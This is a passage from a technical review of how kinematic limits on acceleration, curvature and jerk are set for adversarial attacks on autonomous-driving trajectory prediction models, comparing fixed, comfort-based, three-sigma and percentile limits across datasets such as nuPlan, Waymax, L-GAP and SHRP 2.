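They describe the bounds as realistic but do not derive them. They set much looser limits on the vehicle's starting state, which could differ from the recording by up to 5 m in each direction, 5 m/s in speed and 45° in heading. To compensate, they sampled 200,000 paths per vehicle and discarded any that left the road or hit another road user.

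In the *Supplementary Material* to *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues say they follow the "standard values" of AdvSim, but their penalty for unrealistic motion covers only heading, speed, acceleration and curvature. It omits AdvSim's limit on lateral acceleration, the only one that restricted curvature more tightly as speed rose.

Schumann and colleagues also use an absolute limit of 0.2 1/m on curvature. Their relative limits, which they took from AdvDO, let acceleration move at most 2 m/s² and curvature at most 0.05 1/m from the recorded values. AdvSim uses the same two numbers, but there 2 m/s² limits the acceleration itself and 0.05 limits how fast curvature can change.

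Under AdvSim's limit, a car needs four seconds to go from driving straight to a curvature of 0.2 1/m. Under the relative limit, an attack on a straight drive can switch the curvature from +0.05 to −0.05 1/m in a single 0.1 s step, 20 times as fast as AdvSim's limit allows. To do the same in a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase and a typical steering ratio of 15 to 1, a driver would have to turn the steering wheel by about 240° in 0.1 s.

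### Limits in simulators, benchmarks and standards

Driving simulators need similar limits to recognise impossible motion. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), a simulator built on Waymo's recorded drives, flags any step with an acceleration above 6 m/s² or a curvature above 0.3 1/m. Fu, Gulino and colleagues set these limits by computing the recording car's control actions, taking roughly the largest values and rounding up. The limits therefore come from data and become fixed only when someone applies them to other datasets.

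Even a limit set near the maximum can reject recorded driving. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports a kinematic infeasibility rate of 4.33% for recorded drives in the Waymo data, compared with 0.10 to 0.14% for three learned driving models. Real cars did not perform impossible manoeuvres, so measurement error is the most likely cause. Yao's noise estimate for Waymo's recording car implies acceleration errors of up to 2 m/s², and curvature is unreliable near standstill. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) applies a curvature limit of 0.3 1/m to vehicles other than the ego vehicle, and sets curvature to zero below 0.6 m/s to handle the low-speed problem.

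Comfort limits are instead used to judge how smooth a ride is. They determine part of the score in nuPlan, a benchmark in which planning software drives a simulated car through recorded scenes. The documentation of nuplan-devkit, the benchmark's software, lists seven thresholds for acceleration, jerk and yaw (the car's rotation as seen from above), based on an examination of expert drives. A drive is comfortable only if it stays within all seven.

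In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) loosened several of these thresholds to test planners in dense city traffic. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives round figures as examples of comfort thresholds.

Standards are a less direct source of limits. ISO 15622, on adaptive cruise control, and UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, restrict what an automated system may do. They are therefore a poor guide to how people drive, though they may suit a budget for the ego vehicle's own commands. IEEE 2846 is more relevant because it covers the assumptions an automated vehicle should make about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but it leaves the values to the developer. None of the three provides a ready-made limit for a human-driven adversarial vehicle, and the table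 below contains no values from them.

| Source | Limits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Acceleration about 10 m/s² | What a top sports car can reach |
| *Model Validity in Observers* | Lateral acceleration 0.5 · μ · g (4.9 m/s² if μ = 1) | Range in which the kinematic bicycle model is valid |
| Wang, Pun and colleagues | Acceleration ±2 m/s², lateral acceleration ±3 m/s², curvature ±0.2 1/m, change of curvature 0.05 1/m per second | Plausible motion of adversarial vehicles |
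| Schumann and colleagues | Curvature ±0.2 1/m | Drivable attacks on a prediction model |
| Fu and colleagues | Acceleration ±6 m/s², curvature ±0.3 1/m | Flagging impossible motion |
| *ReactSim-Bench* | Curvature ±0.3 1/m, with curvature set to zero below 0.6 m/s | Flagging impossible steering by other vehicles |
| nuplan-devkit | Acceleration −4.05 to 2.40 m/s², lateral acceleration ±4.89 m/s², jerk along the direction of travel ±4.13 m/s³, total jerk 8.37 m/s³, yaw rate ±0.95 rad/s, yaw acceleration ±1.93 rad/s² | Comfort of a planner's driving |
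| Canevaro and colleagues | Acceleration −6 to 4 m/s², jerk along the direction of travel 6 m/s³ | The same, in dense city traffic |
| *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* | Lateral acceleration 3 m/s², jerk 4 m/s³ | Examples of comfort thresholds |

### Physical limits allow an emergency stop at every step

A physical limit applies to each time step separately and does not account for how rare an allowed value is. If a car can brake at 10 m/s², the attack may do so at every step, which slows the car from 15 to 3 m/s in 1.2 s. Ivanovic and colleagues found accelerations above 3.9 m/s² in under 1% of cases. Lowering the limit to 6 m/s², as in Waymax, makes the braking milder, but the attack can still brake that hard at every step.

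Adding a position limit does not solve the problem. Suppose a budget allows 10 m/s² in either direction and a distance of 0.9 m from the recorded path. At ten steps a second, an attack can stay within both limits while alternating between full acceleration and full braking. The car's speed rises by 1 m/s and falls back five times a second, but after 1.2 s the car is only 0.6 m ahead of its recorded position.

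No real car could follow that path, because engines and brakes take time to respond. The acceleration changes by 20 m/s² in 0.1 s, a jerk of 200 m/s³, which is 48 times nuPlan's comfort threshold. Limits on individual values ensure that each value is possible on its own, but the sequence is drivable only if the budget also limits how quickly acceleration and curvature change.

### A curvature limit means something different at every speed

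Lateral acceleration is speed squared times curvature:

a_lat = v² · κ

A turn of the steering wheel that is harmless in a car park can therefore be impossible on a main road. The table applies this formula to the curvature limits of Schumann and colleagues. The last column shows the curvature at which lateral acceleration would reach AdvSim's limit of 3 m/s².

| Speed | Lateral acceleration at 0.2 1/m | Lateral acceleration added by 0.05 1/m | Curvature that gives 3 m/s² |
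|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 1.8 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 0.33 1/m |
| 5 m/s | 5 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² | 0.12 1/m |
| 10 m/s | 20 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 0.03 1/m |
| 15 m/s | 45 m/s² | 11 m/s² | 0.013 1/m |
| 30 m/s | 180 m/s² | 45 m/s² | 0.003 1/m |

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the absolute limit allows a turn that needs more than four times the grip of a dry road. The relative limit is also too loose at this speed, since a curvature change of 0.05 1/m gives a car that was driving straight a lateral acceleration of 11 m/s². The absolute limit exceeds what dry-road friction allows above about 7 m/s, and the relative limit above about 14 m/s.

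A position limit shortens such a swerve but doesn't prevent it. With a sideways acceleration of 11 m/s², a car takes 0.4 s to drift 0.9 m, so at 10 Hz an attack could apply the full curvature change for about four steps.

This weakness probably had little effect on the results of Schumann and colleagues, because their cars were turning left at low speed. After the attacks on control actions, the average curvature was between 0.005 and 0.007 1/m, compared with 0.006 1/m in the recordings. An average can hide brief peaks, but the attacks clearly did not rely on constant hard steering. The weakness would matter more if the same budget were used on motorway data.

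Cao and colleagues tested AdvDO on more varied traffic and noticed that one version of their attack could produce large turning rates, which they still considered feasible. They also showed 50 adversarial paths on a map to five licensed drivers, who on average judged that 2.2 of the 50 broke traffic rules. This suggests that most of the paths respected lanes and rights of way, but a line on a map doesn't show whether the car would need an acceleration of 3 or 11 m/s² to follow it.

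The simplest remedy is to keep the curvature limit for low speeds and add a fixed limit on lateral acceleration, as AdvSim did. A lateral acceleration limit of 3 m/s² is stricter than the curvature limit above 3.9 m/s. nuPlan's thresholds have a similar effect, although none of them is stated in terms of speed or curvature. Its yaw rate limit permits a curvature of 0.32 1/m at 3 m/s, while its lateral acceleration limit permits only 0.022 1/m at 15 m/s.

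### Comfort limits exclude firm braking

A car braking at a constant deceleration a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2a). From 50 km/h, that is 48 m at AdvSim's limit of 2 m/s², 24 m at nuPlan's 4.05 m/s² and 16 m at the 6 m/s² of Canevaro and colleagues. A driver who stops in 20 m, perhaps because the car in front has stopped suddenly, brakes at 4.8 m/s² and fails nuPlan's comfort test. This braking is firm but ordinary, and a good test of a prediction model should include it.

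Canevaro and colleagues had a practical reason to loosen the limits. They converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into nuPlan's format and scored the original human driving. Its score dropped from about 90 to 65 with nuPlan's default thresholds. But they had also changed safety thresholds, and they attribute most of the drop to false safety violations, so the drop is weak evidence about the comfort limits alone.

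Even with the looser limits, the human drives passed the comfort test in only 90.8% of scenarios. Some of the failures could come from false spikes created by the linear interpolation used to convert the data from 12.5 to 20 positions a second. *V-Max* (2025), a framework for training driving software on Waymo's data, initially adopted nuPlan's bounds too, and its developers concluded that the comfort metric needed further investigation.

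The mismatch is worse in dangerous situations. Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in the CARLA simulator, applies nuPlan's thresholds to scenarios that often call for hard braking or sharp swerving. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that the correct response in these scenarios is outside the comfort bounds by construction, while a car that barely moves passes easily. It also criticises the all-or-nothing rule, under which a slight overshoot counts as much as a violent one. An attack budget with comfort limits would be biased in a related way, because it would restrict the test to calm driving and leave out the hard braking that a prediction model also has to handle.

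Some comfort limits are fairly loose, however. nuPlan labels lateral accelerations of 1.5 to 3 m/s² as high in its scenarios, yet its comfort threshold is 4.89 m/s². The acceptable level also depends on the driver. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler et al., 2026) uses separate limits for normal and aggressive drivers and a stricter profile for public transport. Its two driver profiles allow harder braking than acceleration because passengers tolerate braking better. A symmetric range such as AdvSim's ±2 m/s² does not account for this difference.

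### Arguments for and against fixed limits

Fixed limits make results easier to compare. For example, a team attacking one model on nuScenes and a team attacking another on Waymo can both use a limit of 6 m/s². If each team instead used the largest acceleration in its data, the nuScenes limit would be over 20 m/s².

Fixed limits, such as those derived from tyre friction, are also unaffected by tracking errors, which can change a dataset's maximum or percentiles. This independence from the data matters most when the dataset is small or specialised. For example, a thousand left turns in a simulator contain little information about how people brake on a motorway, but the same friction limit applies to both.

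The third advantage of fixed limits is that outsiders can check them. Anyone can multiply 0.2 1/m by the square of a speed and see that the result is impossible. Finding a similar flaw in a limit computed from data requires the dataset, the filter settings and the code.

These advantages are smaller than they seem. The limits in Waymax and nuPlan originally came from recorded drives, so they reflect the habits of particular drivers and any errors left in the data. The effect of a limit also depends on the sampling rate. Brief, sharp braking can exceed a limit of 4 m/s² in 10 Hz data and still pass at 2 Hz.

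How a quantity is computed matters just as much. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) identifies several errors in how Bench2Drive applies nuPlan's thresholds. Bench2Drive's code doubles all jerk values and smooths the signals over a much shorter window than nuPlan does, which leaves more noise. It also compares a smoothed yaw rate with the threshold for yaw acceleration. nuPlan's yaw thresholds are in radians, while CARLA reports degrees, so without a conversion a limit of 0.95 rad/s (54°/s) becomes 0.95°/s. Fixed limits are therefore comparable only if their units, sampling rate and smoothing are reported with them.

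Strict fixed limits can also conflict with the recording. Suppose a driver brakes at 5 m/s² and the budget combines AdvSim's absolute limit of 2 m/s² with a relative limit of 2 m/s². The relative limit allows values from −7 to −3 m/s² and the absolute limit allows −2 to 2 m/s², so no value satisfies both, not even the recorded one. Whoever sets the budget must either exclude such drives, which removes the hardest braking from the test, or widen the absolute limit wherever a credible recorded value exceeds it.

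## Limits taken from data: extremes, averages and percentiles

Limits computed from recorded drives adapt to the traffic they come from, and some of them always allow the recorded driving itself, which a strict fixed limit can rule out. Attack studies have computed them from a dataset's lowest and highest values, or from its mean and standard deviation. After their own limits proved too loose, Schumann and colleagues suggested in 2025 using a percentile, the value that a chosen share of the data does not exceed. The three methods give similar results on clean data but very different ones when the data contain outliers.

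### The lowest and highest recorded values

In the 2025 attack of Schumann and colleagues, each change δ(t) to the recorded acceleration a(t) had to satisfy

max(−2, a_min − a(t)) ≤ δ(t) ≤ min(2, a_max − a(t))

The 2 is the relative limit in m/s², and a_min and a_max are the lowest and highest accelerations in the dataset. The work began as a master's thesis by Hagenus (2024), *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*. The table of limits in the thesis lists only "Data" for the absolute limits on acceleration.

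The method has one clear advantage. No recorded value can lie outside the dataset's own extremes, so leaving a drive unchanged is always allowed.

These extremes are a poor estimate of the car's physical limits, although Hagenus describes them that way. A dataset's maximum is far below what a car can do if every driver in the dataset was cautious, and a single tracking error can put it far above.

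The maximum also grows with the amount of data, even if every value is correct. If accelerations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², the largest of 1,000 independent values is typically around 3.3 m/s² and the largest of a million is around 4.9 m/s². Two teams that record the same kind of traffic for different lengths of time will therefore get different limits.

L-GAP, the dataset in the 2025 experiments, shows the problem with taking limits from a dataset's extremes. Schumann and colleagues note that several of its simulated left turns ended in collisions, with accelerations and curvatures well outside normal driving. A car that goes from 10 m/s to a standstill in one step of 0.1 s has an acceleration of −100 m/s². With a_min at −100 m/s² and a relative limit of 2 m/s², the absolute limit on braking would matter only where the recorded acceleration was already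 below −98 m/s², so in practice only the relative limit restricted the changes.

### The mean plus or minus three standard deviations

The search attack of Zhang and colleagues uses a rule that depends less on any single value. They computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of five quantities across all trajectories in the test data: speed, acceleration along the direction of travel, lateral acceleration, and the rate of change of each acceleration. Every value on the altered path had to stay within 3σ of its mean.

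Zhang and colleagues state that the range μ ± 3σ covers 99.9% of the data if the values are normally distributed. It would actually cover 99.7%, and covering 99.9% would take μ ± 3.29σ. They may have used the one-sided figure, since 99.87% of a normal distribution lies below μ + 3σ.

The assumption of normality matters more than this slip. Drivers accelerate gently most of the time and occasionally brake hard, which produces heavier tails than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. In a Laplace distribution, a common model for data with a sharp peak and long tails, three standard deviations cover 98.6% of the values, so the rule excludes about five times as many values as intended. For any distribution with a finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that three standard deviations cover at least 88.9% of the values.

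The upper limits that Zhang and colleagues obtained differ widely between datasets. NGSIM covers motorway traffic, and the other two cover city traffic.

| Dataset | Speed | Acceleration | Lateral acceleration | Change of acceleration | Change of lateral acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape (2 Hz) | 21.1 m/s | 9.9 m/s² | 1.9 m/s² | 16.8 m/s³ | 3.2 m/s³ |
| NGSIM (5 Hz) | 20.8 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² | 2.0 m/s³ | 0.9 m/s³ |
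| nuScenes (2 Hz) | 17.2 m/s | 2.6 m/s² | 0.9 m/s² | 3.9 m/s³ | 1.1 m/s³ |

The acceleration limit for Apolloscape is almost four times the one for nuScenes, although both datasets record city driving at the same sampling rate. Assuming the mean is near zero, Apolloscape's standard deviation is 3.3 m/s². If the values were normally distributed, cars would be speeding up or slowing down at more than 3.3 m/s² about a third of the time. That is implausible for city traffic, so errors in the data or in the calculation have probably inflated the figure. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand that their limits were physically reasonable. A car can just about brake at the Apolloscape limit of 9.9 m/s² on a dry road, but hardly any car can speed up that quickly.

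The limits on lateral acceleration, by contrast, are too low for ordinary turns. A car turning at a city junction at 5 m/s, with a turning radius of 10 m, has a lateral acceleration of 2.5 m/s². That is more than twice the nuScenes limit and also above the Apolloscape limit, even before the attack has changed anything. Cars drive straight most of the time, so the standard deviation is small and the rule treats ordinary turns as outliers.

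Collisions can also make the three-sigma rule useless. When Schumann and colleagues ran the search attack on L-GAP, the average acceleration on the altered paths reached 49 m/s² in one version of the attack. If the attack kept to its three-sigma limits, the standard deviation must have been at least about 16 m/s². Even if one value in a hundred came from a collision, those values would have to be around 160 m/s² to produce such a large standard deviation. Either the simulator stopped or moved cars very abruptly, or the attack did not apply its limits as intended. Schumann and colleagues mainly blame the lack of relative limits, but they also list the collisions as a limitation.

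### What half a percent of errors does to each limit

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 acceleration values, of which 50 (0.5%) are errors, half at +20 m/s² and half at −20 m/s². The rest are correct and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s².

The maximum is now 20 m/s². In a clean dataset of this size it would be around 4.

The three-sigma limit follows from the variance. The mean is still zero, so the variance is the average of the squared values:

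σ² = 0.995 · 1² + 0.005 · 20² = 2.995

σ = 1.73 and 3σ = 5.2 m/s²

The errors make up one value in 200 but contribute two thirds of the variance, because the calculation squares each value's distance from the mean. They raise the limit from 3.0 to 5.2 m/s².

The 99th percentile of the magnitude (the size of the acceleration, ignoring its sign) is the limit that 1% of all values exceed. The errors account for 0.5%, so correct values make up the other 0.5%. The limit is therefore the magnitude that about 0.5% of the correct values exceed, which is 2.81 m/s². Without the errors, it would be 2.58 m/s².

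| Limit on the magnitude | Clean data | With 0.5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | about 4 | 20 |
| Three standard deviations | 3.00 | 5.19 |
| 95th percentile | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 99th percentile | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| 99.4th percentile | 2.75 | 3.29 |
| 99.5th percentile | 2.81 | anywhere between the largest correct value and 20 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.29 | 20 |

A percentile limit breaks down abruptly. At the 99.4th percentile it is still usable, but from the 99.5th upwards the errors fill the whole share that the limit leaves out, and the limit itself can land on one of them. If ε is the share of errors and p the chosen level as a fraction, the limit works only if

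1 − p > ε

It also helps to choose a percentile that excludes more data than there are errors. If it excludes twice as much, about half of the excluded data is real driving, and the errors shift the limit only slightly. The size of the errors doesn't affect a percentile limit as long as they lie beyond it. Errors of 200 m/s² would raise the three-sigma limit to 43 m/s² but leave the 99th percentile at 2.81 m/s².

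Nobody knows the exact share of errors, but counting impossible values gives a lower bound. On a dry road, almost any recorded acceleration above 10 m/s² is either an error or a collision. Faulty tracks provide another estimate. Yao's plausibility test removed 6.81% of the tracks of other cars in Argoverse 1 for impossible motion. If each removed five-second track had one misplaced position, three of its roughly 50 accelerations would be wrong, which comes to 0.4% of all values. That error rate would make the 99.9th percentile unreliable but leave the 99th usable.

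An analyst could also repair the three-sigma rule by discarding every value outside the limits and repeating the calculation until no values fall outside them. In the example, the first pass removes the errors, and the limit returns to about 3.0 m/s². Real accelerations have heavy tails, so each pass would also discard some genuine hard braking. A percentile is simpler and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

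Limits taken from data still need a sensible selection of data. If half of all values are zeros from parked cars, the 99th percentile in the clean example drops from 2.58 to 2.33 m/s², and the three-sigma limit drops from 3.0 to 2.1 m/s².

### A percentile limit that widens for hard driving

A percentile limit excludes some recorded driving by design. It can therefore conflict with the relative limit when a driver brakes hard, leaving no permitted value, as a strict fixed limit can.

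Schumann and colleagues outline a solution in the discussion of their 2025 results. They suggest setting the bound at some quantile (a percentile expressed as a fraction), "only increasing for samples where this new bound is surpassed". They give no formula, but the idea is easy to write down. Let q_lo and q_hi be the chosen quantiles for braking and for speeding up. The absolute limits at time step t are then

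lower limit(t) = min(q_lo, a(t))

upper limit(t) = max(q_hi, a(t))

The quantiles are the limits unless the recorded value lies outside them, in which case the recorded value becomes the limit on that side.

Suppose q_lo is −4 m/s², q_hi is 3 m/s² and the relative limit is 2 m/s². In a normal drive, with recorded accelerations between −1 and 2 m/s², the limits do not widen. When the driver accelerates at 2 m/s², the relative limit allows 0 to 4 m/s², but q_hi caps this at 3 m/s², so the attack can choose any value from 0 to 3 m/s².

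The proposal does not specify whether the limit widens only at the time step where the driver exceeded it, as in the formula above, or for the whole trajectory. In the second case, the lowest recorded value replaces a(t) in the lower limit. The table shows the permitted range at four steps of a drive in which the driver brakes increasingly hard, reaching −7 m/s².

| Recorded acceleration | No widening | Widening for one step | Widening for the whole trajectory |
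|---|---|---|---|
| −1 m/s² | −3 to 1 | −3 to 1 | −3 to 1 |
| −3 m/s² | −4 to −1 | −4 to −1 | −5 to −1 |
| −5 m/s² | −4 to −3 | −5 to −3 | −7 to −3 |
| −7 m/s² | none | −7 to −5 | −7 to −5 |

Unless the limits are widened, the attack has to soften braking of −5 m/s² whether or not this misleads the model, and it has no permitted value at −7 m/s². Widening them for one step solves both problems, but the attack can then only make the braking gentler wherever the recording exceeds the quantile. Widening them for the whole trajectory lets the attack brake at −7 m/s² a little earlier than the driver did. That seems realistic, since the car did brake that hard in the recording.

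The wording of the proposal slightly favors taking the limits from the whole trajectory, because elsewhere Schumann and colleagues use "samples" for entire recorded drives. This also seems the better choice on clean data. It is riskier on poor data, because one false value of −60 m/s² would remove the absolute limit on braking from every step of the drive. This matters most in an attack without relative limits, which could then brake at −60 m/s² throughout.

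Widening the limits only at the faulty step limits the error to that step but doesn't remove it. The attack would still be restricted to values between −60 and −58 m/s² there, so every altered path would contain an impossible jolt. Whichever version a team uses, it should first check the recorded values against a physical limit and correct or exclude any drive that exceeds it.

The group's later work does not seem to have taken the idea further. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues published a journal version in the ACM Journal on Autonomous Transportation Systems in 2026, adding *via Future State Perturbation* to the thesis title. In the abstract, they mention tests on two prediction models and multiple datasets, but no quantile limit. Also in 2026, Schumann and colleagues used the same attack on L-GAP and on rounD, a drone dataset of German roundabouts, in experiments on randomized smoothing,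 a defence that averages predictions over noisy copies of the input. They varied the position limit from 0.25 to 1 m, referred to the earlier work for the other constraints, and reported no comparison of control limits.

Such a comparison would need little new software. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmarking platform with twelve datasets and ready-made attacks on both positions and control actions. A team could run the same attack with limits based on the dataset's extremes, a plain quantile and both kinds of widening, and count how many drives each version makes impossible to attack.

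### Braking and speeding up need separate percentiles

A percentile of the magnitude sets the same limit for braking and speeding up, and the three-sigma rule does nearly the same when the mean is close to zero. But drivers brake harder than they accelerate. Suppose half of all values are braking and half are speeding up, each half shaped like one side of a normal distribution, with spreads of 1.5 and 1 m/s² respectively. The 99th percentile of the magnitude is then 3.5 m/s², while separate limits that leave out 0.5% of the data at each end would be −3.9 and 2.6 m/s². The single limit is too strict for braking, and its limit on speeding up is a third higher than the separate one.

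Errors may not be evenly divided between the two tails of the data. In the earlier example, errors at each end made up 0.25% of the data, so limits that leave out 0.5% at each end would work. If all the errors were false braking, they would fill the 0.5% left out at the lower end and the braking limit would fail, so it is worth counting impossible values separately for each direction.

### How many drives stay within the limit

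A 99th percentile taken over time steps does not keep 99% of drives within the limit. The drives in the 2025 experiments had 24 time steps, half of them observed and half to be predicted. If each step independently had a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, the share of drives with at least one exceedance would be

1 − 0.99²⁴ = 0.21

About one recorded drive in five would exceed the limit at least once. To keep 99% of drives within the limit throughout, it would have to cover 99.96% of the steps. In the clean example, this would raise the limit from 2.58 to 3.53 m/s².

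Real accelerations are correlated from one step to the next, and the limits of Zhang and colleagues give a rough idea of how strongly. If neighbouring values have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the change between them is σ · √(2(1 − ρ)). For NGSIM, the limit on the change of acceleration comes to 0.39 m/s² per step of 0.2 s, and the limit on acceleration itself is 1.46 m/s². If both means are near zero, this implies a correlation of 0.96. The same calculation for nuScenes, with steps of half a second, gives about 0.7.

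Exceedances therefore come in runs. A driver who brakes beyond the limit for 0.8 s produces eight in a row at 10 Hz. If all exceedances came in runs of eight, only about 4% of the drives would contain any. The true share can lie between 1% and 24%, depending on how the exceedances cluster, and the simplest way to find it is to count the drives that contain at least one.

The choice between coverage per time step and coverage per drive depends on whether the limit widens. If it does, a drive that exceeds the limit at some point is still usable, so coverage per time step is good enough. If it doesn't, each such drive is a problem, and the limit should be based on whole drives. To set it, an analyst takes the hardest braking in each drive and uses a percentile of those values.

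Errors in the data cause more trouble for limits set over whole drives than for limits set over single steps. If 0.5% of steps are wrong and the errors are scattered at random, 11% of 24-step drives contain at least one error. A limit meant to cover 95% of drives would then fail, although the 99th percentile over steps still works on the same data.

A percentile limit, like a fixed limit, lets the attack use the highest permitted value at every step. An additional percentile limit, for example on the average acceleration over one second, would restrict this.

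### How much data a percentile needs

A percentile far out in the tail depends on few values. If a limit leaves out 0.5% of 20,000 independent values, 100 values lie beyond it. That number varies randomly by about √100 = 10, or 10%, which is tolerable. A limit that leaves out 0.1% requires 100,000 values for the same precision.

L-GAP may contain less evidence about extreme accelerations than its size suggests. Schumann and colleagues used 1,024 left turns with 22 informative acceleration values each, or about 22,500 in total. A 0.5% tail contains about 113 values, but one episode of hard braking can last 20 steps, so those values might come from only six episodes.

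They might also come from one or two people, since 16 drivers made all the turns. Repeated drives by the same person carry less information than drives by different people. A standard approximation for the effective number of drives is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

Here n is the number of drives, m is the number of drives per person, and r is the correlation between two drives by the same person. L-GAP has 64 drives per person on average. With r = 0.1, its 1,024 drives are equivalent to 140 independent ones, and with r = 0.3, to only 51. The formula strictly applies to averages, so it is only a rough guide for a percentile in the tail, but it shows that recording the same 16 people for longer would help very little.

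To check whether a limit depends on one person, the analyst can leave out each driver in turn and recalculate the percentile. If leaving out one driver moves the braking limit from −4 to −3 m/s², the original limit mostly reflects that driver's braking. A fuller method, the bootstrap, draws 16 drivers at random with replacement, keeps all of each driver's drives and recalculates the limit, repeating the process perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the results measures the limit's uncertainty. Public datasets rarely identify the drivers of nearby cars, but the same methods work with recording locations in place of drivers.

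If the limit is unstable, a lower percentile such as the 95th is safer, because more data lie beyond it. A lower percentile also makes the budget stricter, so with very few drivers a fixed limit may be better.

The drives used to compute the limits also matter. Zhang and colleagues computed theirs from the test data, so an outlier in an attacked drive loosens the limits on the attack. Using the training data or another dataset avoids this and keeps the limits the same when the test drives change.

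### Naturalistic driving studies as reference data

In a naturalistic driving study, volunteers make their everyday trips in cars fitted with sensors and cameras. One of the largest, the American SHRP 2 study, ran at six locations from 2010 to 2013. Beale and Ali (2025), in *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development*, processed all 5.4 million of its trips, which covered over 34 million miles and involved more than 3,400 drivers.

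Such a study avoids two problems of the usual prediction datasets. It has enough drivers for a stable percentile, and its cars carry inertial sensors that measure acceleration along and across the direction of travel, so researchers don't have to compute it from noisy positions.

The summaries by Beale and Ali cover speed, speeding, distance to the car ahead, time gap and position in the lane, but not acceleration. For acceleration, Beale and Ali refer to earlier catalogues, including *The Surface Accelerations Reference* (2023), which Ali compiled with McLaughlin and Ahmadian.

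Speeding data show why normal driving has to be measured. On roads with a limit of 65 mph (105 km/h), drivers aged 16 to 19 covered more than three quarters of their miles at up to 15 mph above it. A budget that capped speed at the legal limit would exclude most of their driving.

Percentiles also depend on who is driving. On the same roads, the youngest drivers followed the car ahead with a time gap of less than 1.5 s for 48% of the miles with gap data, compared with 30% for drivers aged 65 to 69. The shortest 1% of gaps were below roughly 0.3 s for the younger group and 0.5 s for the older. An attacker can drive like either group, so a budget based on the older drivers alone would be too strict.

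Beale and Ali therefore provide two kinds of distribution, one that pools all miles and one that shows the differences between individual drivers. In a pooled distribution, a small group can determine the tail. Suppose one driver in ten brakes harder than 3 m/s² in 6% of time steps and the others do so in 0.5%. If all of them drive equally long, the pooled share is about 1%, so the pooled 99th percentile of braking is close to 3 m/s². But nine in ten drivers brake that hard only about half as often as the average across all drivers. Computing a percentile for each driver and comparing them shows this difference.

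Percentiles also depend on whether the data are weighted by distance or time. The published plots weight the data by miles, but an attack changes time steps of equal length, so a percentile for an attack budget should be weighted by time, which the underlying tables also record. For example, a driver who spends half the time at 10 m/s and half at 30 m/s covers three quarters of the distance at the higher speed. If hard braking takes up 2% of the time at the lower speed and 0.4% at the higher one, its share is 1.2% by time but only 0.8% by distance.

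The data on lane position could improve position limits. Schumann et al. and Zhang et al. derived their limits of 0.9 and 1 m from the space beside a car in the middle of its lane. A car that is already 0.4 m off centre would cross the line if it moved 0.9 m further in the same direction. The SHRP 2 summaries record lane position in steps of 10 cm, so they can show how often drivers are that far from the centre.

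Reference limits of this kind do not automatically apply to another dataset. The study covers light vehicles on American roads more than a decade ago. An inertial sensor also records brief peaks and vibration that are absent from smoothed positions at 2 Hz, so an analyst should convert the measurements to the sampling rate and smoothing of the attacked dataset before taking a percentile. Similar limits from the two datasets support each other. If the attacked dataset gives a much wider limit, the analyst should first check it for remaining errors. A much narrower limit probably means that its drives contain too little hard braking.

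## Limits that vary with speed, road and traffic

Drivers brake and steer much harder at a junction than on a motorway, so a limit set at a single percentile of a whole dataset tends to be too tight for junctions and too loose for motorways. Bosetti, Da Lio and Saroldi (2013), in *On the human control of vehicles*, recorded about 35 hours of driving by 24 people on a 53 km Italian route with town streets, country roads and a motorway. The table shows the range that contained 90% of the drivers' accelerations.

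| Part of the data | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | −0.89 m/s² | 0.96 m/s² |
| Up to 40 km/h | −1.79 m/s² | 1.49 m/s² |
| 40 to 70 km/h | −1.24 m/s² | 1.13 m/s² |
| Over 70 km/h | −0.38 m/s² | 0.55 m/s² |
| Roads with tight bends | −1.63 m/s² | 1.38 m/s² |
| Roads without tight bends | −0.38 m/s² | 0.56 m/s² |

A braking limit set at the 5th percentile of all driving would permit more than twice the braking at the 5th percentile for speeds above 70 km/h, but only half of that for speeds below 40 km/h. A budget would use more extreme percentiles, where the differences can be larger. *Quantifying the effect of roadway, driver, vehicle, and location characteristics* (2021), an analysis of the American SHRP 2 data, found that the speed category of the road affected acceleration more than any other factor studied. The rate of accelerations above a given threshold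 differed between road categories by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on the threshold.

Drivers also accelerate, brake and corner gently at very low speeds. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Characteristics of Driver Acceleration Behavior and Its Probability Model*, analysed 3,432 hours of everyday driving by 32 people, mostly around Shanghai. Braking, acceleration and cornering were all strongest between 5 and 10 m/s (18 to 36 km/h). A single speed group from 0 to 40 km/h therefore mixes slow queueing traffic with some of the hardest driving in the data.

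Pooling also distorts cornering limits. In the distribution that Liu, Zhao and colleagues fitted, the 99th percentile of lateral acceleration is about 1.4 m/s², whereas the Italian drivers often reached about 2.5 m/s² in roundabouts. The data come from different countries, but a limit of 1.4 m/s² would rule out ordinary driving through roundabouts almost anywhere.

### Grouping the data

The simplest remedy is to group the recorded values by speed and take a percentile within each group. The table illustrates this with 100,000 hypothetical braking values whose strength follows an exponential distribution within each group.

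| Speed (illustrative) | Braking values | Mean braking | 99th percentile of the group | Share beyond the pooled limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m/s | 30,000 | 0.80 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² | 3.0% |
| 10 to 20 m/s | 30,000 | 0.50 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² | 0.4% |
| Over 20 m/s | 40,000 | 0.25 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² | 0.001% |
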